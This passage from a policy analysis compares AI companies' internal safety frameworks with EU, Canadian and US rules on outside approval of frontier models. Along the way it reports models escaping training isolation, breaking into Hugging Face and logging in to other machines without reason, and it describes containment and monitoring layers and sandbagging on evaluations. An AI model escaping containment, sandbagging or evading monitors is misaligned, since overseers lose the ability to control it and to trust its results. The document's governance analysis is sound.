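Which models the framework covers may matter more than the tests, because a model outside the framework doesn't have to take them. OpenAI's examples of covered systems mostly involve deployment. The unreleased research model behind the Hugging Face break-in could easily have fallen outside those examples. 日本時事新聞 reported that it was about the same size as an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework allows OpenAI to assess a model partway through development, but only if the company itself forecasts that the model might pose a severe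 risk by then.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a companion document covering the company's legal obligations, sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It has three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, and the top two hacking tiers closely match High and Critical. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory.

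According to the newer document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. In the earlier arithmetic, this raises s, the share of missed hazards that reach stricter review, but only for abilities that OpenAI tests for. The company must also write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which gives a later investigator specific claims to check. Outside experts remain optional here too.

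### From research to staff use to release

The three stages in OpenAI's November 2026 process, with a safety review before each move, differ in the protections that the company relies on.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it doesn't think current training methods alone can make a model safe enough. Frontier training runs without an internet connection. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a restricted environment around the model's work, a virtual machine that separates that work from the underlying computer, and a barrier between the whole computing cluster and the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these layers. Software monitors everything the models do. If it detects that one has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. Staff can also use a central control system to cut off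 a research job's output within 35 seconds.

Moving a model to staff use is a large step because it leaves isolation and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Cheating is easier to catch, for instance, when the model writes out its plan in its reasoning. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also adds the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in its public products.

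Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools, and reviews any alerts from when staff were using it. It publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

Those outsiders arrive after staff have started using the model. OpenAI's four embedded assessors may now see some problems earlier, although researchers said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that their access was much narrower than the company had promised.

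The consequences of a failed review also depend on the stage. Refusing to let a model leave research delays OpenAI's own work, while refusing release delays a product that customers may be waiting for. The same advisory group may check decisions at every stage, but it will probably face the most commercial pressure at the end, after the company has spent the most.

The Safety and Security Committee is more independent than the other bodies in this process. It belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and its duty is to the organisation's mission. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. That is a stronger check than a staff panel whose advice the leadership can reject. But the approval is still internal, and the public depends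 on the company to disclose what the committee has decided.

### A written safety argument before training continues

The November process focuses on moves between stages, but a model can become more dangerous within a stage. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines address this by calling for a written safety argument before a frontier training run starts or continues. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI systems change in ways that make them harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

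According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, the training team has to explain in the argument how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour (for example, by finding exercises that reward cheating), how it will contain the model, and how it will monitor the model during training. The company should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

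Someone other than the authors then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissenting report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

These vetoes make the group a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. If three reviewers each approve 40% of hazardous runs and make unrelated mistakes, only 6.4% of hazardous runs get past all three. If each also approves 90% of safe runs, together they wrongly hold about 27% of them. But three executives who read the same file and work for the same company are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. The dissenting report should help by giving them a second account of the evidence, though its author may still lack the independence to press an unwelcome point.

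The guidelines also address incentives more directly than the 2025 framework does. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. A veto has little effect if the head of research gets credit for finishing a model but not for preventing an accident.

Under another part of the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This depends less on anyone's courage because staff who want to continue have to act, rather than the worried employee, as in an ordinary approval system. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered security flaw undermines the safety argument.

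Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is valid, and the board's safety committee should be able to see the argument, but only senior leaders can veto a run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so they show what the company intended to do but not how often an executive would stop a run.

### Astra, the first Critical model

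Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the company's top-tier requirements. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached Critical for hacking. It immediately extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Previously, it had required this monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra.

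On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then, the stricter safeguards had been in force for more than three weeks. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, or if its rules had applied only at release, Astra's training could have continued under the old controls during that time.

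The precautions were a substantial burden, more than a company would have needed to take on just to look careful. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Many Astra jobs stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

But the case also exposes a weakness in the written rule. The 2025 framework doesn't list the safeguards that a Critical model needs, but it commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, it was still promising the update.

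Meanwhile, some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new security requirements. This was consistent with a halt only if those requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard. OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged whether each job met them and decided which jobs could resume. It may well have made good decisions, but no outsider had to agree with any of them. An outside approver would have been most useful here, because the rule was unfinished and the company was writing the rest of it while some work on a valuable model was paused.

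### How twelve companies' frameworks score

OpenAI's framework is more detailed than many. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

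The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept, specified a capability level at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for risks nobody had yet thought of.

Without a numerical limit, it is hard to hold a company to its own rules. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is sufficient. If the company had committed to a number in advance, an outsider could at least argue about whether the evidence showed that the risk was within that limit. The risk would still be hard to estimate, for the same reasons that L, the size of the harm, is so uncertain in the decision rule above.

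These scores rate what companies publish, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The criteria also come from older industries with decades of accident data, and some may suit AI poorly. But it is harder to call the standard behind the 52% figure impossible, because it includes only practices that at least one AI company had already put in writing.

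The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, also grades companies, and it considers more than their frameworks. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader range of tests. The institute also sends companies a survey, which has 16 questions on whistleblowing and only three on internal deployment.

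### What an internal audit would add

A company can follow its framework badly without anyone lying. A team may misjudge whether an update is large enough to report, or start using a model before the paperwork is complete. An internal audit function is a group of employees who look for these failures. It is independent of the managers whose work it checks, and it reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for internal audit functions at AI companies in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer employees somewhere to take their concerns. Banks and other large companies have long had such functions, so AI developers wouldn't need to invent one.

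At OpenAI, for example, auditors could pick 50 recent model changes that teams had considered too minor for a Capabilities Report and decide whether they agreed. This would be a small version of the random checks described earlier. They could also compare the date of each safety review with the date staff first used the model, or set off a false alarm to see how quickly anyone stopped the job. The auditors could do all of this without being better than the safety team at judging whether a model is dangerous.

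This also limits what an audit can establish. Auditors might find that the advisory group had every report it needed on Astra and followed every step, even if the group was wrong about the model.

Internal audit also isn't external approval, even when the auditors are independent of management. The company employs them, and the board receives their findings and can decide to accept the risk. The public may never learn that they found anything. Their work would still let an outside approver rely more on the company's records and spend its time on the model itself.

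### Should companies be able to change their own rules?

Companies defend flexible rules by arguing that fixed ones go out of date. OpenAI's framework says that developers now release models more often and can add abilities with less new training. In October 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to public policy, proposing that governments agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn more.

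Astra partly supports this argument. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its original framework, written mostly in 2023, was outdated for models that can hack on their own. The company tightened its monitoring within weeks of the July break-in. If it had needed a regulator's permission for every change to its safety rules, it might have acted more slowly.

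Competition gives companies another reason to want flexibility. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, one careful company's restraint prevents much less harm. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to lower its requirements in that situation, provided that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if competitors did not, it made the related argument that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace of development.

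A company can also use the same flexibility to loosen a rule just when the rule starts to cost it money. Anthropic's promise to pause mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic removed the promise before an outsider could hold the company to it. A sincere belief that the change makes the world safer doesn't remove the conflict of interest. OpenAI's clause about rivals has the same problem, because OpenAI itself judges whether the clause's conditions are met.

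Publishing rule changes helps, but companies often do so after the changes take effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and important ones go to the directors of two boards for oversight. The company publishes its reasons within 30 days of an update, so outsiders can criticise a weaker rule only once it is in force.

The case for flexibility is much stronger for some rules than for others. A company needs to be able to replace a test that models have learned to beat, or shut off a network connection the same afternoon. It has far less need to raise a danger threshold quickly or drop a promise to pause. If developers could tighten their rules freely but needed outside consent to weaken them, they would keep most of the speed that OpenAI showed in August. The hard cases would be changes that tighten a rule in some ways and weaken it in others,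 such as replacing a strict but outdated test with a newer one that more models pass.

### Whether the rules work in practice

People might not follow even a perfect framework under pressure. OpenAI's monitoring rule from August 2026 is an unusually clear example because the company published both the rule and a later timeline. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

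On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. Detection and the handover to a person worked, but if the August rule covered this class of alert, staff missed its deadline for stopping by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

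Testing can fall short in a similar way. In July 2026, after staff use revealed bad behaviour that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and replayed some of the old incidents under it. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other running machines without a good reason. The replay was a sensible check on known failures, but it couldn't show how the system would handle a kind of misbehaviour that staff hadn't yet noticed.

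A company can also change who carries out its rules without changing the text. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given its work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders in each area reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Either arrangement would fit the 2025 framework, which gives the key decisions to the advisory group and the leadership. But it could matter a great deal whether the people running the tests have their own manager or report to someone responsible for shipping a product.

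Much of the missing evidence probably already exists inside the companies. OpenAI's framework provides for records of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A yearly count of how many models the group reviewed, how many it held back and how often leadership overruled its recommendations would reveal few technical secrets and give outsiders their first real measure of whether internal approval ever holds a model back.

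## What laws and government agreements require

Legislators could require companies to disclose how often internal review holds back a model, and some have begun to require safety records. Far fewer require developers to wait for outside approval. The rules that do mostly cover particular uses of AI, such as face recognition, and leave the most capable general-purpose models under lighter rules.

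### The European Union's two routes for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU product law. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose appears on a list of sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, courts and elections.

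Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a company (the "provider") must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most providers can do this themselves by examining their own quality management and technical file, signing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark. This route amounts to internal documentation because no outsider needs to see the file beforehand, although the law prescribes what the file must contain and regulators can demand it later.

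The other route is review by a notified body, an organisation (often a private testing company) that a national government has authorised to check products. The notified body examines the same quality management and technical file. It can ask for the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing, and, as a last resort, get access to the model. The provider can't sell the system without a certificate from the notified body. If the notified body refuses one, it must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. This is full external approval, although the provider chooses and pays the notified body.

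Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require a check by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or read their emotions, for example by guessing whether shoppers are angry. Their providers may choose the self-check if they have fully applied the EU's official technical standards. If those standards don't exist yet, or the provider has applied only some of them, the outside check is compulsory unless the provider has followed substitute specifications from the European Commission. Every other listed use, such as helping to keep a power grid running, takes the self-check. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, which normally involves a notified body.

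The Act's preamble explains this limit by saying that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while the listed uses carry a different kind of risk. It calls the limit suitable for an initial phase, and the Commission can later extend the notified-body route to other uses. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of competent reviewers, but it means the EU decided which uses belong in its strict tier partly by which reviewers were available.

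Classification also relies on the provider. A company can conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though it appears on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasons, and it can't use this exception if the system profiles people. But nobody outside the company has to agree before the product goes on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change and documented it during the original assessment.

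EU legislators have also postponed most of this. The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026, but in May 2026 the Council and the Parliament agreed on later dates:

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
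| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Under a less prominent provision, a provider that wants to test a listed high-risk system on real people before selling it, outside a regulator's supervised test programme, must have a national authority approve its testing plan. Unless national law rules this out, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, so an overworked authority can end up approving a plan that nobody there has read.

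### Canada's numbered tiers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a simpler form of tiering. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. Before using the software, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines the tier.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer review | Approval to operate |
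|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, and brief | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

The peer-review duty requires the department to consult experts and publish either the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. A reviewer may come from another public body, a university or a research organisation, or may be a contractor the department pays. The department can also meet the duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It doesn't have to follow the reviewer's advice, so peer review is external assessment rather than approval. Publication still gives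 the review some force, because a department that ignores a critical review has to do so in public.

Level IV goes further by barring the department from operating the system without approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. The ministers belong to the same government, but they are outside the department that wants to use the system.

The weak point is again the sorting, because the department answers the questionnaire about its own project. The assessment also takes 15% off the project's raw impact score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation. A system with a raw score of 54% then drops from level III to level II and no longer needs the deputy head's approval. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but the department gets the lower score before anyone independent has checked that the safeguards work.

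### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models aren't high-risk systems in themselves, so they never go to a notified body. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. The provider then has to test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

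The July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models sets out a detailed way to meet these duties. Delaney and colleagues note that it binds only the companies that sign it, while others must show compliance with the Act in some other way. Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions.

A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. That conclusion rests partly on quick benchmark tests, which the company normally runs. If a model underperforms on those tests, accidentally or by sandbagging, it can look similar to the earlier model and avoid the outside evaluation that might have exposed the mistake.

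The other exception applies when the company can't find qualified evaluators despite a proper search. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than OpenAI's promise of outside testing "when available and feasible", because the company has to show that it looked. But the field has only a few hundred specialists, so an honest search could easily fail.

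Even an evaluation that finds serious risk doesn't by itself stop a release. Under the code, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need the office's consent. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't have to use any of these powers before a model goes on sale.

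The code's definition of "use" includes the developer's own internal use, and signatories must report how they have used a model to build, oversee or test other models. But Delaney and colleagues describe the EU framework as less clear about internal use than the American state laws, because the Act doesn't specify whether it covers such use.

### Three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has substantially the same text, and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three put their main duties on large frontier developers.

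| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Large frontier developers |
| Main document | A public safety framework | A public safety framework | A public safety framework |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
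| Official consent before release | No | No | No |

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of a model. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and report to the state on these internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same figures.

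These laws make a company's promises enforceable but let the company choose them. Delaney and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act set no minimum standard for the plan that a developer must write and follow. A company that commits itself to a strict test can break the law by failing it, while a company with a vague framework has much less that it could violate. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it allows such a change if the developer publishes the new version of its framework and its reasons within 30 days.

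Suppose Heron 2, the hypothetical model from earlier, could break into well-protected software. Its developer would have to follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment. If the framework allowed release, the developer could put the model on sale that day. If the developer violated its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties.

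The case for such a light law is that legislators don't yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that regulating early may lock in bad policy, while regulating late may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving public bodies a way to verify what the companies disclose. The means of verification are so far less developed than the trust placed in companies, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

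Incident reports are one means of verification. A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That moves Illinois up a step to external assessment. But a yearly audit could easily miss a period of internal use as short as Mythos Preview's. Auditors can examine how a company runs its reviews, but they will often arrive too late to affect a particular model.

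### A voluntary federal review

Congress has not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it, so federal oversight relies on agreements, presidential orders and older laws. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the government announced similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

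On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The process was to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

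The government gets that access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order sets no standard that a model must meet and no procedure for what happens if the reviewers dislike what they find. It also explicitly provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

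The order has a better trigger than most of the company frameworks. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, decides whether a model is covered, based on its measured capability. But this helps only with models that developers choose to submit, and a company that hasn't noticed how well its model can hack has little reason to submit it. The trigger also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

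The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that gather sensitive details about models could also attract hackers.

Outsiders can't judge how well officials have dealt with these problems, because the framework is secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing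 might not volunteer, because they didn't know what it would involve. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered.

### How export controls stopped two Anthropic models

Ten days after the president signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

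| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Fable and Mythos |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
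| 8 July | OpenAI receives the government's go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for something other companies may still export without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for every customer. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days later, found the legal authority plausible but the facts still unclear.

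Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) later reported that Amazon had warned officials about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon had given a warning. Both accounts could be true, since a warning might have prompted the evaluation.

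An anonymous person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that account is right, one part of the government blocked the model three days after another part had cleared it. The first review may have missed the weakness, or the officials may have disagreed about how much it mattered. Either way, passing the voluntary review did not guarantee that the developer could keep the model on the market.

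Accounts also conflict on how far the department backed down. S&P Global described the controls as "partially" reversed after about two and a half weeks, which fits the letter of 26 June but not the decision of 30 June. The letter cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, by the count in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and left Fable 5 blocked. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the decision removed the licensing requirements.

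The controls therefore ended completely, but with conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on procedures for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

The episode also shows that a hold can cause harm. Axios reported that allied countries lost cyber capabilities when the models became unavailable. That loss counts toward D, the harm from delay, in the earlier decision rule.

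### Whether federal review became compulsory

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and the article's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October piece on the framework's open questions, so the two pieces aren't independent opinions. But the main evidence comes from the companies and officials themselves.

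OpenAI said it was limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its CEO, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

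None of this created a legal duty to submit a model for review, and the executive order remains voluntary on its face. The Commerce Department's letter does not strictly contradict the order, although the Center for American Progress calls the two a stark contradiction. The order's ban on licensing limits only what the section that contains it authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The department acted under one of those laws, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

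Review is optional in law, but in June and July 2026 two companies waited for the government's agreement before broadly releasing their leading models. Anthropic was under a binding order, while OpenAI complied with a request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony makes the threat behind such requests fairly plain. It is harder to establish whether later launches have also waited, because the framework is secret and a company that delays a model at an official's request may never announce it.

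Commercial pressure could have a similar effect without any threat. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes security executives who expect customers to start treating federal review as a sign of trustworthiness. One added that large developers would absorb the process more easily than small ones.

The Commerce Department's power is a form of external approval, but it lacks most of what makes a notified body's decisions predictable. There is no published standard for AI models, and Kessler testified that an is-informed letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the other departments that review licence applications. Lutnick could also change the list of permitted users "at any time". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argues that it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. The complaint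 is partly self-interested, though members of both parties questioned the agency's methods at Kessler's hearing.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

By September 2026, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, did not sign.

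*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers. The internal team resembles the internal audit function that Schuett recommended. Because the accord covers training, it applies at an earlier gate than the June order.

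The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On 3 December, the White House published dates for the commitments, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out as follows:

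| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

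Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards in place. That could work well if the auditor helps expose gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them would later be checking its own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the board meeting is only an aim, so a company could meet every deadline by February before any outsider has assessed its models.

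### Which regimes contain real external approval

Most of the regimes stop at a step below external approval:

| Regime | Highest step it requires or offers | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified-body route | External approval | Before sale |
| EU AI Act, provider's own check | Internal documentation | Before sale |
| EU code of practice | External assessment, with two exceptions | Before release |
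| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Internal documentation, partly public | Release, with reports on internal use |
| Illinois's SB 315 | External assessment from 2028 | None; the audit is yearly |
| Canada's directive, levels II and III | External assessment | Before use |
| Canada's directive, level IV | External approval by ministers | Before use |
| Executive Order 14409 | External assessment, voluntary | Before early release to partners |
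| White House accord | External assessment, voluntary | None |
| Commerce Department export controls | External approval while a control is in force | Foreign access, at any time |

The EU's notified bodies and Canada's Treasury Board are the clearest examples of outside approval, because the rules establish in advance who must apply and who decides. Neither process was designed for frontier models. The EU process will not be compulsory for listed biometric systems until December 2027, and the Canadian process applies only to federal departments.

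The US government is the only outside body whose consent has held up the release of a frontier model, and that depended on officials choosing to intervene. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is better defined but works similarly, since the provider can proceed until the Commission acts. Both powers can help against a danger that someone has noticed, but neither requires routine approval before release or makes anyone look for dangers that internal review has missed.

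Export controls did restrict a developer's internal use of its models in one respect, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, as did its customers. This was a side effect of how export law treats foreign nationals, and American staff could keep using the models. None of these regimes routinely requires a frontier developer to get outside approval before it trains a model or gives it to its own staff. OpenAI would not have needed anyone's permission for the July test in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

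## Proposals for mandatory approval and the objections to them

Proposals to make AI developers get permission for their most capable models go back to at least 2023. Most would require permission before public release. Some newer ones would also cover internal deployment. A few would let officials halt a model still in development, and only that kind of power could have applied to the July test.

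### The early case for licences

A 2023 framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office proposed that companies register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. OpenAI openly supported licensing of powerful models at the time, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

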